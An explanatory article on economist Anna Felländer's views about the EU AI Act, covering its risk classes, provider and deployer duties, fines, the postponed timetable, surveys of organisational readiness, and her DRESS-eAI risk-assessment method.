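# Anna Felländer on the EU AI Act and whether organisations are ready for it

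## Anna Felländer and the law she comments on

Anna Felländer is a Swedish economist and entrepreneur who works on AI governance, the rules, roles and checks that keep an organisation's AI systems within the law and its own ethical limits. She founded a Swedish company in this field in 2018 and is now president of the European office of Asenion, which sells governance software. She also comments publicly on the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU's legislators postponed its most demanding requirements in July 2026, and these do not apply yet.

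### From bank economist to AI governance

Halmstad University introduced Anna Felländer, a guest on its podcast, as an economist who had advised the government and served as a chief economist at Swedbank, one of Sweden's large banks. The introduction doesn't date either post or name the government office. In 2018 she founded the AI Sustainability Center, later renamed anch.AI, which assessed AI systems and the organisations that use them for legal and ethical risk. Its method is DRESS-eAI, which Felländer published with four co-authors in 2022.

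Fairly AI, a Canadian company, then acquired anch.AI, and the merged business was named Asenion after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his laws of robotics. Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, a repost of the launch release, is undated, but it describes nine years of work on anch.AI's framework, starting in 2016, so the merger probably took place in 2025. Fairly AI contributed software agents that test systems for fairness, privacy and security, and anch.AI contributed the assessment framework. By their own count, the two companies had together assessed more than 300 AI models.

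Felländer therefore has a commercial interest in what she recommends. Asenion markets its platform as a fast track to compliance with the Act, and she used nearly the same words in the release. More organisations will buy such a product if they believe that the Act is demanding and that they are behind. This doesn't mean she is wrong, but her claims are worth checking against sources without a commercial interest.

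### Ethical harm as pollution

Her starting idea comes from economics. In *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, a short interview with the data and AI outlet Hyperight, she says she began by viewing AI's ethical risk as a "negative externality", or "AI pollution". She adds that the large technology companies did not take responsibility for it and still do not.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory nor its customers pay the laundry bill, so the goods sell too cheaply and the factory produces more goods and smoke than it would if it bore the full cost. The same problem can arise when a bank buys a credit-scoring system. The software firm earns its fee and the bank saves staff time. If the system wrongly marks down applicants from certain districts, they lose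 their loans, and nothing in the contract requires the bank or the supplier to compensate them.

The comparison works best in cases like this one, where the injured person had no say in the purchase and may never learn that a system was involved. It is weaker where the harm also costs the company customers or damages its reputation, because the company then has its own reason to prevent it. Discrimination and loss of privacy are also harder to measure than smoke, which can be counted in tonnes. They have no common unit, and Felländer offers none in the interview, so it is hard to apply the remedy economists tend to favour, a tax equal to the damage.

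The two remaining remedies are to make the polluter compensate the injured afterwards or to impose rules beforehand. The EU has leaned towards the second. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by an AI system, but withdrew it in 2025. Lawyers at Gerrish Legal, writing in the EU chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), interpret the withdrawal as a shift towards preventive regulation. Victims can still sue under product liability and national negligence law, but the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to prove what caused the harm. In Felländer's terms, the Act is therefore the EU's main means of making companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on outsiders.

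### Four levels of risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. What counts is mainly the use, so the same technique can be free of special duties in one product and under strict duties in another. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, sorts AI systems into four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. One example is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. There are now nine bans.
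- **High risk.** The Act permits these systems under strict duties. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters belongs here.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness: a chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** A spam filter needs no approval and carries almost no duties under the Act.

Most systems fall into the two lower risk levels. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capability. Nearly everything Felländer's companies sell concerns the high-risk level, as do most of the arguments about readiness.

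### Two routes to high risk

Article 6 provides two ways for a system to count as high-risk. The first is based on product safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

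The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk by this route, although no product safety law applies to it.

Article 6(3) opens a way out of Annex III. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The wording, reproduced in *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*, allows this in four cases:

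- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Software that converts CVs into a uniform layout could qualify for the exemption, but not software that ranks the applicants by expected performance.

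The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down the assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities that ask for it. An organisation that classifies its systems carelessly can therefore miss every duty that follows, and the mistake may go unnoticed outside the organisation until an authority checks.

### Who must do what

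An organisation's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. Under the Act's amended definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Either can be a company or a public authority. An agency that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. A buyer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying it.

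The duties below apply to high-risk systems. Providers' duties are in Articles 8 to 21 and the later articles on assessment and monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the full text of most deployer duties.

| Who | What they must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Risk management: identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | 9 |
| Provider | Data governance: use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and examine them for bias | 10 |
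| Provider | Documentation: write technical documentation and build in automatic logging | 11, 12 |
| Provider | Human oversight: design the system so that people can supervise and stop it | 14 |
| Provider | Conformity assessment: show before sale or use that the system meets the requirements, then declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register | 43, 47–49 |
| Provider | Monitoring after sale: collect experience from use, correct faults, report serious incidents | 20, 72, 73 |
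| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, and keep any input data it controls relevant and representative | 26(1), 26(4) |
| Deployer | Oversee: assign people with competence, training and authority | 26(2) |
| Deployer | Monitor: watch the system at work; if it presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities | 26(5) |
| Deployer | Keep logs under its control, normally for at least six months | 26(6) |
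| Deployer | Inform workers before using the system at work, and inform people whom its decisions concern | 26(7), 26(11) |
| Public body as deployer | Register its use, and refrain from using a system missing from the EU database | 26(8), 49 |
| Public body as deployer | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | 27 |

For many Annex I products, an outside body carries out the conformity assessment. Providers of Annex III systems normally assess their own work. Of these systems, only biometric ones may need an independent assessment body, which the Act calls a notified body. Annex III assessments therefore depend heavily on the quality of the provider's internal process.

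The fundamental rights impact assessment, in the last row, covers most Annex III uses but not critical infrastructure. Private companies that provide public services must also carry it out, as must deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and what it will do if harm occurs.

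The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI or the AI Omnibus, changed some of these duties, mostly by lightening them. It left Articles 9 and 26 as they were but rewrote Article 4 on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

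Deployers may reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, must supply a questionnaire template for the latter. Smaller companies may file simplified technical documentation. For Annex I products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product safety law already protects people equally well, so that the matching AI Act duties can cease to apply.

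One change lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Data protection law normally forbids processing such data, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats groups differently. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers, and to providers of other systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and no other data would do. These organisations must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

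### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* takes from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers in the table above, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

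The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized, at the second and third levels. The maximum fine for neglecting a provider's duties has therefore fallen from €15 million to €3 million for a firm with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million.

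Two gaps matter for the public sector. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. The list of second-level breaches includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends largely on national law.

Compliance vendors often quote the highest rate. In the release that announced Asenion, Fairly AI said fines of 7 per cent put more than €40 billion at stake across businesses. That rate applies only to banned practices. A company that documents its recruitment software badly faces a maximum of 3 per cent, and the actual fine may be far lower because penalties must be proportionate.

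### The dates now in force

Under the original timetable, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The main reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that define phrases like "appropriate human oversight" in terms an engineer can test. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply.

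The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) explains that the Commission first wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it judged the standards and support tools ready, with a fixed latest date. The legislators dropped the link to readiness and kept the latest dates. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun to apply.

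| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
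| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they no longer depend on when the standards are ready. The two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date. Organisations that wait for the full set may have little time left before December 2027.

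The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that its provider launched before the relevant date, unless someone later changes its design significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that if one unit was sold in time, the exemption also covers all later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes the systems.

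## What she says about the Act and why she thinks organisations are not ready

Felländer has commented on the EU AI Act since 2021, the year the Commission proposed it. Most of her published remarks are a sentence or two in an interview, a press release or a seminar abstract, and the longest is a Swedish article for lawyers. Her position has hardly changed. She argues that technical teams build AI on their own, that the law will make this costly, and that companies that organise themselves better will win customers' trust.

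### Her statements since 2021

In 2021 she spoke at the Data Innovation Summit about avoiding the legal and financial risks of AI. The outline on Hyperight includes the warning that organisations "must be prepared" for the coming EU rules. According to TBTech's *Creating sustainable, trustworthy AI*, a report on the talk, she said ethical questions don't belong with the legal or technical team alone. Engineers may trade accuracy against explainability, or profit against the company's values, without anyone else noticing. She also expected the regulation to give European organisations a competitive edge.

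In 2022 anch.AI raised $2.1 million from investors. In the announcement, CDO Magazine's *Former AI Sustainability Center anch.AI Secures US$2.1 Million in Seed Funding*, Felländer said that companies often develop AI "in a silo", without joint technical, legal, ethical and business oversight. *A European Perspective on Enterprise AI Risk*, an undated page from her investor Benhamou Global Ventures, quotes her as saying that "all organizations must have an ethical filter on their AI solutions". Her company was selling something close to this, and at the 2021 summit she had called its screening tools "ethical AI filters".

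She explained the silo problem most fully in Norstedts Juridik's *Grundprincipen är regelefterlevnad, allt annat är etik*, an undated comment on a 2022 report about the legal profession. Lawyers cannot read code, she writes, programmers get no guidance on the organisation's principles, and sometimes only the business team knows where a system will be used. The technical team and the lawyers also understand the word "fairness" differently. She calls the Act a new "GDPR moment", after the EU's data protection law, and says companies can treat it as an administrative "wet blanket" or as a chance to build trustworthy business models.

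In the same article, she writes that under the Act's risk-based classification, high-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose and on the danger to people's safety and fundamental rights. She expects extensive reporting and auditing in finance, transport, education, recruitment, the public sector and the courts, and a transparency duty for chatbots. This is broadly accurate, although the Act lists particular uses and not whole sectors, so a bank's credit scoring is high-risk but its fraud detection isn't. She doesn't say whether the EU drew the lines between classes in the right places, or whether a company can easily tell where its own systems fall.

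The idea of stages of readiness comes from company slides hosted by KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. In *Innovation humans can trust* (2022), anch.AI offers to take customers "from Unprepared to Reactive to Proactive". It doesn't define the stages or estimate how many organisations are at each. The slides have a 2022 copyright line, but the company probably revised them later, because they cite a maximum fine of 7 per cent of revenue and the original proposal had 6 per cent.

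The written material on two of her 2024 appearances gives little detail. The abstract for a February seminar, Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024), says it will cover how companies can turn the regulation's risks into a competitive edge. The description of a June podcast, Halmstad University's *Ethical Ai with Anna Felländer* (2024), lists the Act as a topic but gives none of her arguments about it.

She answered the Act's critics most directly in January 2025, in Scandinavian MIND's *The ethics of AI (with Anna Felländer)*. She said that opponents say the Act will hamper growth, productivity and innovation, but that for start-ups "there's a great value in clarity and guardrails". In the Asenion launch release, reposted by Benhamou Global Ventures, she said that the company's product would strengthen "EU competitive power". She went further in the interview with Hyperight, where she said that the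 Act "will not hamper innovation and the speed of AI adoption" and that it guides European companies to sustainable business models "with AI Governance support", which Asenion sells.

### How ready organisations are

Felländer gives no figure for unreadiness in any of these statements. Others have tried to measure it, mostly by asking people for their opinion.

*Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* reports a 2024 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG. It asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that organisations would be ready for the requirements taking effect over the next 12 months. 47 per cent disagreed, 33 per cent were neutral and 20 per cent agreed. The duties for high-risk AI systems were not due within those 12 months, so some panellists were evidently judging a longer task than the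 question described. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW thought that large organisations would struggle even to identify everywhere they use AI. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore expected established companies with compliance teams to be fine.

Companies were not much more confident that year. More than half of the respondents to a survey in McKinsey's *The European Union AI Act* said they were unclear about the requirements and unsure how to classify their systems. Researchers at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences gave the Dutch companies they surveyed an average compliance score of 56 per cent, according to Legal AIR's *Dutch businesses are not prepared for the arrival of the AI Act*.

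*AI Act high-risk requirements readiness* (Wagner, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared one company's existing methods with each of the high-risk requirements, using interviews with its staff and outside experts. The company, which makes network video products for security and surveillance, already had well-established practices for human oversight, record-keeping, technical documentation and parts of cybersecurity. The largest gaps were in data quality and governance. Interviewees also expected particular trouble with monitoring products after sale and with people's right to an explanation of individual decisions. McKinsey's respondents, by contrast, considered themselves best prepared in data management. They may have worked for different kinds of companies, or they may have overrated themselves.

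By late 2025 many companies were working on compliance. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, report 15 interviews from September and October of that year and a workshop with 15 participants, covering companies and civil society groups. Companies said they were building governance structures and adding compliance checks to everyday development, while some in the market deliberately waited. The researchers chose interviewees for variety and had support from the German AI Association, an industry body. Their study is a good source for the kinds of problems companies face, but it can't show how common each one is.

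The most recent figures for the Nordic countries come from a survey commissioned by NAVEX, which sells compliance software. In January 2026, the polling firm OnePoll surveyed 100 decision-makers in Sweden, Norway and Denmark, all from organisations with more than 500 employees. IT-Branschen's *Uncertainty around AI regulations in the EU is slowing development* reports that 30 per cent said they were fully prepared for the AI rules and 60 per cent said they were preparing. Even in a random sample of 100, the 30 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. It is also hard to know what "fully prepared" meant when most of the technical standards did not exist.

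That spring, Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm in Zagreb, made the much more alarming claim that 78 per cent of organisations had taken no meaningful steps towards compliance. It based the figure on its own clients, gave no sample size and did not define a meaningful step. The figure could be too high for companies in general, since companies may hire a compliance adviser because they are behind, or too low, since those that hire one may be unusually conscientious. In NAVEX's sample, 90 per cent said they were prepared or preparing, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

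These sources support a moderate version of Felländer's warning. Most organisations weren't ready, but by 2026 most large Nordic ones said they had started preparing.

### Whether silos are the cause

Her explanation for this amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. Technical teams build AI without their legal, ethical and business colleagues.
2. As a result, nobody sees all the risks or takes responsibility for them.
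3. The organisation therefore cannot tell which legal duties apply.
4. It then faces fines and loses the trust of customers.

Felländer writes in the Norstedts article that technical teams work without any requirement to follow regulations or the organisation's values. This picture of isolated teams is plausible, but none of these studies measures how common they are. It doesn't fit regulated industries or the video company, which had sound practices in several areas before the Act existed. The German online bank N26, for example, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 per cent with German rules on banks' risk management. Her description probably fits companies with little history of regulation better.

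There is better evidence that responsibility is unclear. In the NAVEX survey, only 26 per cent of respondents called their company's guidelines for safe AI use very clear, and 24 per cent found them unclear. When unsure whether company policy allows it, 24 per cent regularly rely on AI recommendations, 14 per cent do so all the time, and only 8 per cent said they never do. These answers concern people who use AI tools, though, while Felländer's silos are mainly in development. A company that buys its AI can have the same problem without a development team.

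Sometimes another company has the missing knowledge. The forklift maker Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that a provider cannot give a deployer all the necessary information, because it doesn't know what the deployer will use the system for. Bringing the deployer's own departments together would not solve this problem.

Silos can lead to a wrong classification. Suppose that engineers describe a recruitment tool as software for organising CVs. The personnel department knows that managers interview only the top ten candidates on the tool's list, and the lawyers know that ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Unless the three groups talk, the company may wrongly treat the tool as exempt. But a company whose departments do talk can still be unsure. An industrial engineering company told Hacker and colleagues that the EU had not provided the examples it was supposed to give of where high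 risk begins. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola argues that the familiar pyramid of risk levels is not a comprehensive classification, and he uses a decision diagram instead.

The interviews give mixed evidence on trust. Some customers' compliance officers now ask AI suppliers how they are preparing, and tenders have begun to mention the law, so a supplier with good answers may well have an advantage. Others ignore the rules. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment technology company Empion, said that companies that take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage as long as no authority enforces it.

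### The 7 per cent figure

Felländer's companies have usually cited the maximum fine to show the cost of non-compliance. In the 2022 funding announcement, this was 6 per cent of global turnover or €30 million. In the KTH slides, anch.AI offered compliance teams protection from "EU AI Act sanctions up to 7% of revenue", and the Asenion release also used the 7 per cent figure.

But IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, notes in a presentation that fines for breaching providers' and deployers' duties are capped at 3 per cent of turnover. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined at most €30 million for a badly documented high-risk system, not €70 million. At the lower rate, the release's estimate of more than €40 billion at stake would fall to about €17 billion.

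In the Norstedts article, Felländer gave both rates then proposed for fines, up to 6 per cent for prohibited AI and up to 4 per cent for high-risk AI. The company material leaves out the lower rate, although it is the relevant one for most customers who need help with high-risk systems.

A maximum fine of €30 million is still a good reason to prepare, but authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027. Enforcement may also begin slowly. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expected a grace period like the one after the GDPR. In Sweden, the government inquiry into authorities and sanctions delivered its report only in October 2025, according to Setterwalls' *A brief update on Sweden's adaptations to the AI Act* (2025).

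### Late rules as another explanation

Many companies blame the EU for their lack of preparation. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, made this case ten months before the original deadline of August 2026. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, he lists what was missing: harmonised standards, national authorities, guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision.

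This explains some things that silos do not. Tiplu, a German company that makes hospital software, has a head of compliance, Doreen Soeder, and experience with medical device law. Yet Soeder told Hacker and colleagues that the company did not know how anyone would audit it under the Act, and was unsure what to do at once and what to postpone. Companies that hurried to meet the original date also gained little legal advantage over those that waited, because legislators postponed the high-risk duties only days before the first of them would have applied.

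Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told the same researchers that industry had contributed to the delays. He found it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" to cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the debate.

Felländer's likely reply can only be inferred. In the Norstedts article she writes that adaptability is key, and that organisations must know how to implement requirements in a constantly changing environment. She would probably say that a company can list its AI systems, put someone in charge of them and have lawyers and engineers review them together without a European standard. The Act's bans and its AI literacy duty have applied since February 2025, and a company without a list of its AI systems can't be sure that it complies with the bans.

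This would be a good but incomplete reply. If late rules fully explained the lack of readiness, companies would at least have their internal guidelines in order, and the NAVEX figures suggest that many do not. But the reply doesn't help a provider decide how much testing is enough for a high-risk product, or which measure of accuracy an auditor will accept. Silos and late rules probably both contributed, with late rules mattering most for companies that build high-risk systems.

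### Whether the Act hampers innovation

Swedish organisations were already divided over the law in 2021, when the government asked for comments on the proposal. AI Sweden (2021), the national centre for applied AI, saw a "great risk" that the law would substantially limit European competitiveness. It objected to regulating a technology and argued that the EU should regulate harmful outcomes whatever their cause. A ban on social scoring with AI, it argued, would not protect people from social scoring done by other means. AI Sweden also found no clear method behind the high-risk category. It feared that legal uncertainty would drive away investors and skilled people, and that paperwork would favour large companies over small ones. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (2021) warned of damage to competitiveness and overlaps with existing law. Chalmers University of Technology's reply, *Yttrande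 angående remiss av Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler* (2021), was positive overall.

Part of AI Sweden's criticism concerned provisions that never became law, such as a list of techniques used to define AI, which legislators later dropped. Its public work has since turned to helping organisations comply. AI Sweden's *AI Act in focus* (2025) announced six explanatory videos, made with the business-support organisation Almi and with help from IMY and others, and called the Act a "significant step" in the regulation of AI. An organisation can take this practical position and still believe that the law costs too much.

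Felländer's point about clarity has some support. Wagner and colleagues found that interviewees welcomed the planning security the Act offers, although they expected a heavy workload. The software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that it would rather comply with one European act than with 27 national ones. However, many other companies in that study complained that they lacked clarity.

Her stronger claim, that the Act will not slow innovation or adoption, is hard to reconcile with what companies report. Some told Hacker and colleagues that they avoid high-risk products, that customers hesitate to buy AI and that development takes longer. In the NAVEX survey, 55 per cent of respondents had seen at least one AI project halted in the previous year, and 20 per cent said uncertainty about EU rules had contributed to cancellations. Interviewees with an interest in lighter rules may exaggerate,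 and some of the projects may have been rightly cancelled, but the Act has evidently slowed some companies down.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with her own comparison of AI risk to pollution. If the makers of harmful systems have to bear the full cost, we should expect them to sell fewer, and an economist would count that as a success. Felländer could answer that trust will increase demand for better systems by more than the rules reduce it for worse ones. That may be true, but the surveys and interviews so far cover a period before the high-risk duties apply, when companies already bear some of the costs and customers have seen little of the protection.

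## Continuous risk assessment as a route to compliance

Felländer proposes to overcome silos with a risk assessment that several departments carry out together and repeat throughout an AI system's life. DRESS-eAI (Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI) is such a procedure, and it is far more detailed than her public remarks on compliance. Its five authors are more cautious about its legal value than her companies have been in their marketing.

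### How the researchers developed it

*Achieving a Data‑Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that began with a literature review on fairness, transparency and accountability in AI. The review showed that most work focused on technical risks and neglected the organisations that use AI. From 2018 the researchers held round tables and seminars and carried out joint analyses in Stockholm, as part of an initiative with the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova.

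The participants came from 18 organisations, including Ericsson, Microsoft Sweden, the Swedish Tax Agency, the City of Stockholm and Human Rights Watch. The published list of experts adds up to 103 people, if nobody appears in two roles. It includes lawyers, machine learning researchers, ethicists and 11 board representatives of a multinational company.

The researchers asked participants what causes ethical risks in organisations and how to prevent them. They then analysed their notes and sent the results to expert groups for comment. This gave them a wider range of views than a software company would normally hear. But the expert groups came from the same list of participating organisations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a review by outsiders would be. The list also includes no trade union, although recruiting and managing workers is one of the Act's main high-risk uses of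 AI.

### Risks, pitfalls and fundamentals

The method separates harms, their causes and the safeguards against them. It lists eight harms, which the authors call risks: privacy intrusion, amplified discrimination, violation of autonomy, social exclusion, harm to physical safety, harm to information security, misinformation and disinformation, and denial of access to public services. The authors link each to a right, such as the right to privacy or to fair treatment.

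Some of the definitions are hard to apply. In a preprint of *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2021) defined misinformation as harmful information that has "universally been declared as false", a test that hardly any statement would meet. The published version has "regarded as false and harmful to society", but does not specify by whom.

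The causes are four "pitfalls":

- **Misuse or overuse of data.** The system intrudes on people's privacy, or someone uses it for a purpose it was not built for.
- **Bias of the creator.** Developers build in their own values, knowingly or not, or don't understand how the system will work on a larger scale.
- **Immature data and AI.** Developers have trained the system too little, or on unrepresentative data.
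- **Data bias.** The data do not match reality, or they match a reality that the organisation would rather not reproduce. Accurate records of past hiring can have this second fault.

The safeguards are four "fundamentals", which the authors consider minimum requirements for any organisation that wants to use AI ethically:

- **Accountability.** Someone answers for the organisation's decisions and can justify them.
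- **Governance.** The organisation has policies and continuously checks that people follow them.
- **Explainability.** Users and other affected people can get an explanation of the system's decisions in non-technical terms.
- **Transparency.** The organisation can trace how the system reached a decision and find the cause of any harm.

### The six phases

The authors modelled the procedure on ISO 31000:2009, a general standard for risk management, so that organisations would find it familiar. ISO replaced that edition in 2018. Unlike following a harmonised European standard, following ISO 31000 does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

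1. **Scoping.** The organisation describes the system, its purpose and the people concerned, and chooses a project team. Three surveys cover the organisation's size and sector, its preparedness, and the system itself.
2. **Risk scan.** Staff in different roles answer more than 150 questions about the pitfalls and fundamentals.
3. **Risk assessment.** A team from several departments turns the weak points into concrete scenarios and ranks them by likelihood and severity.
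4. **Mitigation.** The team chooses technical or organisational measures and assigns an owner to each priority risk.
5. **Stakeholder engagement.** The organisation asks affected people about the planned measures and may revise them.
6. **Review.** Staff repeat the scan to see whether the measures have worked.

The second phase deals most directly with silos. It divides the questions among eight roles: technical, legal, risk, compliance, communications, sustainability, human resources and business owner. This spares lawyers from guessing what the engineers have tested and engineers from guessing what the business intends. The organisation can also link its published principles to particular questions. If it promises explainable AI and half the relevant answers are "no", management can see that practice falls short of the promise.

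"Data-driven" refers to a central database of answers, scenarios and measures, which the authors use to compare organisations and improve the questions. One early question was whether the organisation had an automated process for data validation. A "yes" looked reassuring, but the authors had wanted to find organisations that relied on automation without human supervision, so they added the words "with human oversight". The revision was sensible, but it shows how much a result can depend on the wording of a question.

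### From an answer to a risk with an owner

Another published question is whether the team has tested the model's results for fairness towards different groups, for example by comparing error rates. It is tagged with governance as the fundamental, data bias as the pitfall and technical as the role. The engineer can answer "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no".

Suppose the engineers of a recruitment tool answer "no". The scan records a weakness in governance and an exposure to data bias. In the following workshop, the personnel manager mentions that the training data come from years when the company hired few women for technical jobs. The team writes down a scenario in which the tool ranks qualified women too low and managers never interview them. The team labels this amplified discrimination and places it on a heat map, a grid that plots likelihood against severity.

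If the scenario is high on both, it becomes a priority. The team might decide to compare error rates for women and men before every release, and make the head of recruitment responsible. Applicants could comment on the plan in the fifth phase, and the engineers would answer the original question again in the sixth.

The ranking depends on the judgement of the people doing it. The authors call it a qualitative analysis and offer no formula for converting a "no" into a probability of harm. This is reasonable where data on past harm are scarce, but two teams could easily rank the same scenario differently. The authors also balance the questions equally across the four pitfalls, although one pitfall may matter far more than the others in a particular system.

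### Sorting harms and sorting uses

DRESS-eAI classifies kinds of harm and their causes, while the Act mainly classifies uses, so a scan result is a poor guide to a system's legal class. For example, an online shop might recommend products based on browsing data its customers never knowingly agreed to share. The system could do badly on privacy and autonomy, but the AI Act would impose almost no duties because the use is not on the Annex III list. The shop may well be breaking data protection law.

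Conversely, a company that ranks job applicants with a carefully tested tool might answer "yes" to nearly every question. The tool is still high-risk, and the provider must meet every duty, because good governance does not move a system into a lower class. An organisation should therefore classify its systems under the Act separately, and preferably first, since the class determines which duties apply and when.

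Some legal scholars would blame the Act for this mismatch, because they think parts of it are not truly risk-based. Legislators fixed the list of high-risk uses in advance, so the duty to manage risks arises only after a system has been classified as high-risk. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall into a listed area, and its provider must then show that an exemption applies. A health application that is not legally a medical device can escape the high-risk duties even if it affects patients. These scholars also object that legislators had little evidence of actual harm when they drew up the categories, and that the Act has no general test for weighing a system's benefits against its risks. EU medical device law does allow benefits to be weighed against risks, for instance when an opaque model is more accurate than one that doctors can interpret.

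This criticism supports the case-by-case assessment that Felländer recommends, but her method, DRESS-eAI, addresses only part of it. Like the Act, DRESS-eAI has no step for weighing benefits. Its heat map also treats violations of rights as a matter of degree, which the same critics consider a mistake in the Act because, in law, an action either violates a right or does not.

Fixed lists also make the law harder to evade than one that relied entirely on self-assessment. A company cannot avoid the duties simply by rating its own system as harmless, although the Article 6(3) exemption leaves some room for this.

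### What providers must add

Article 9 is the best legal support for Felländer's advice. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires risk management for a high-risk system to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also use data collected after launch to look for new risks, and take measures against the risks it finds. The third, fourth and sixth phases of DRESS-eAI involve much the same steps.

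DRESS-eAI is broader than Article 9, which concerns only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The scan also includes matters such as diversity among the designers. But the law is stricter on measures and testing. A provider must first try to remove or reduce a risk by design, then control what it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it must test the system before sale or use against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

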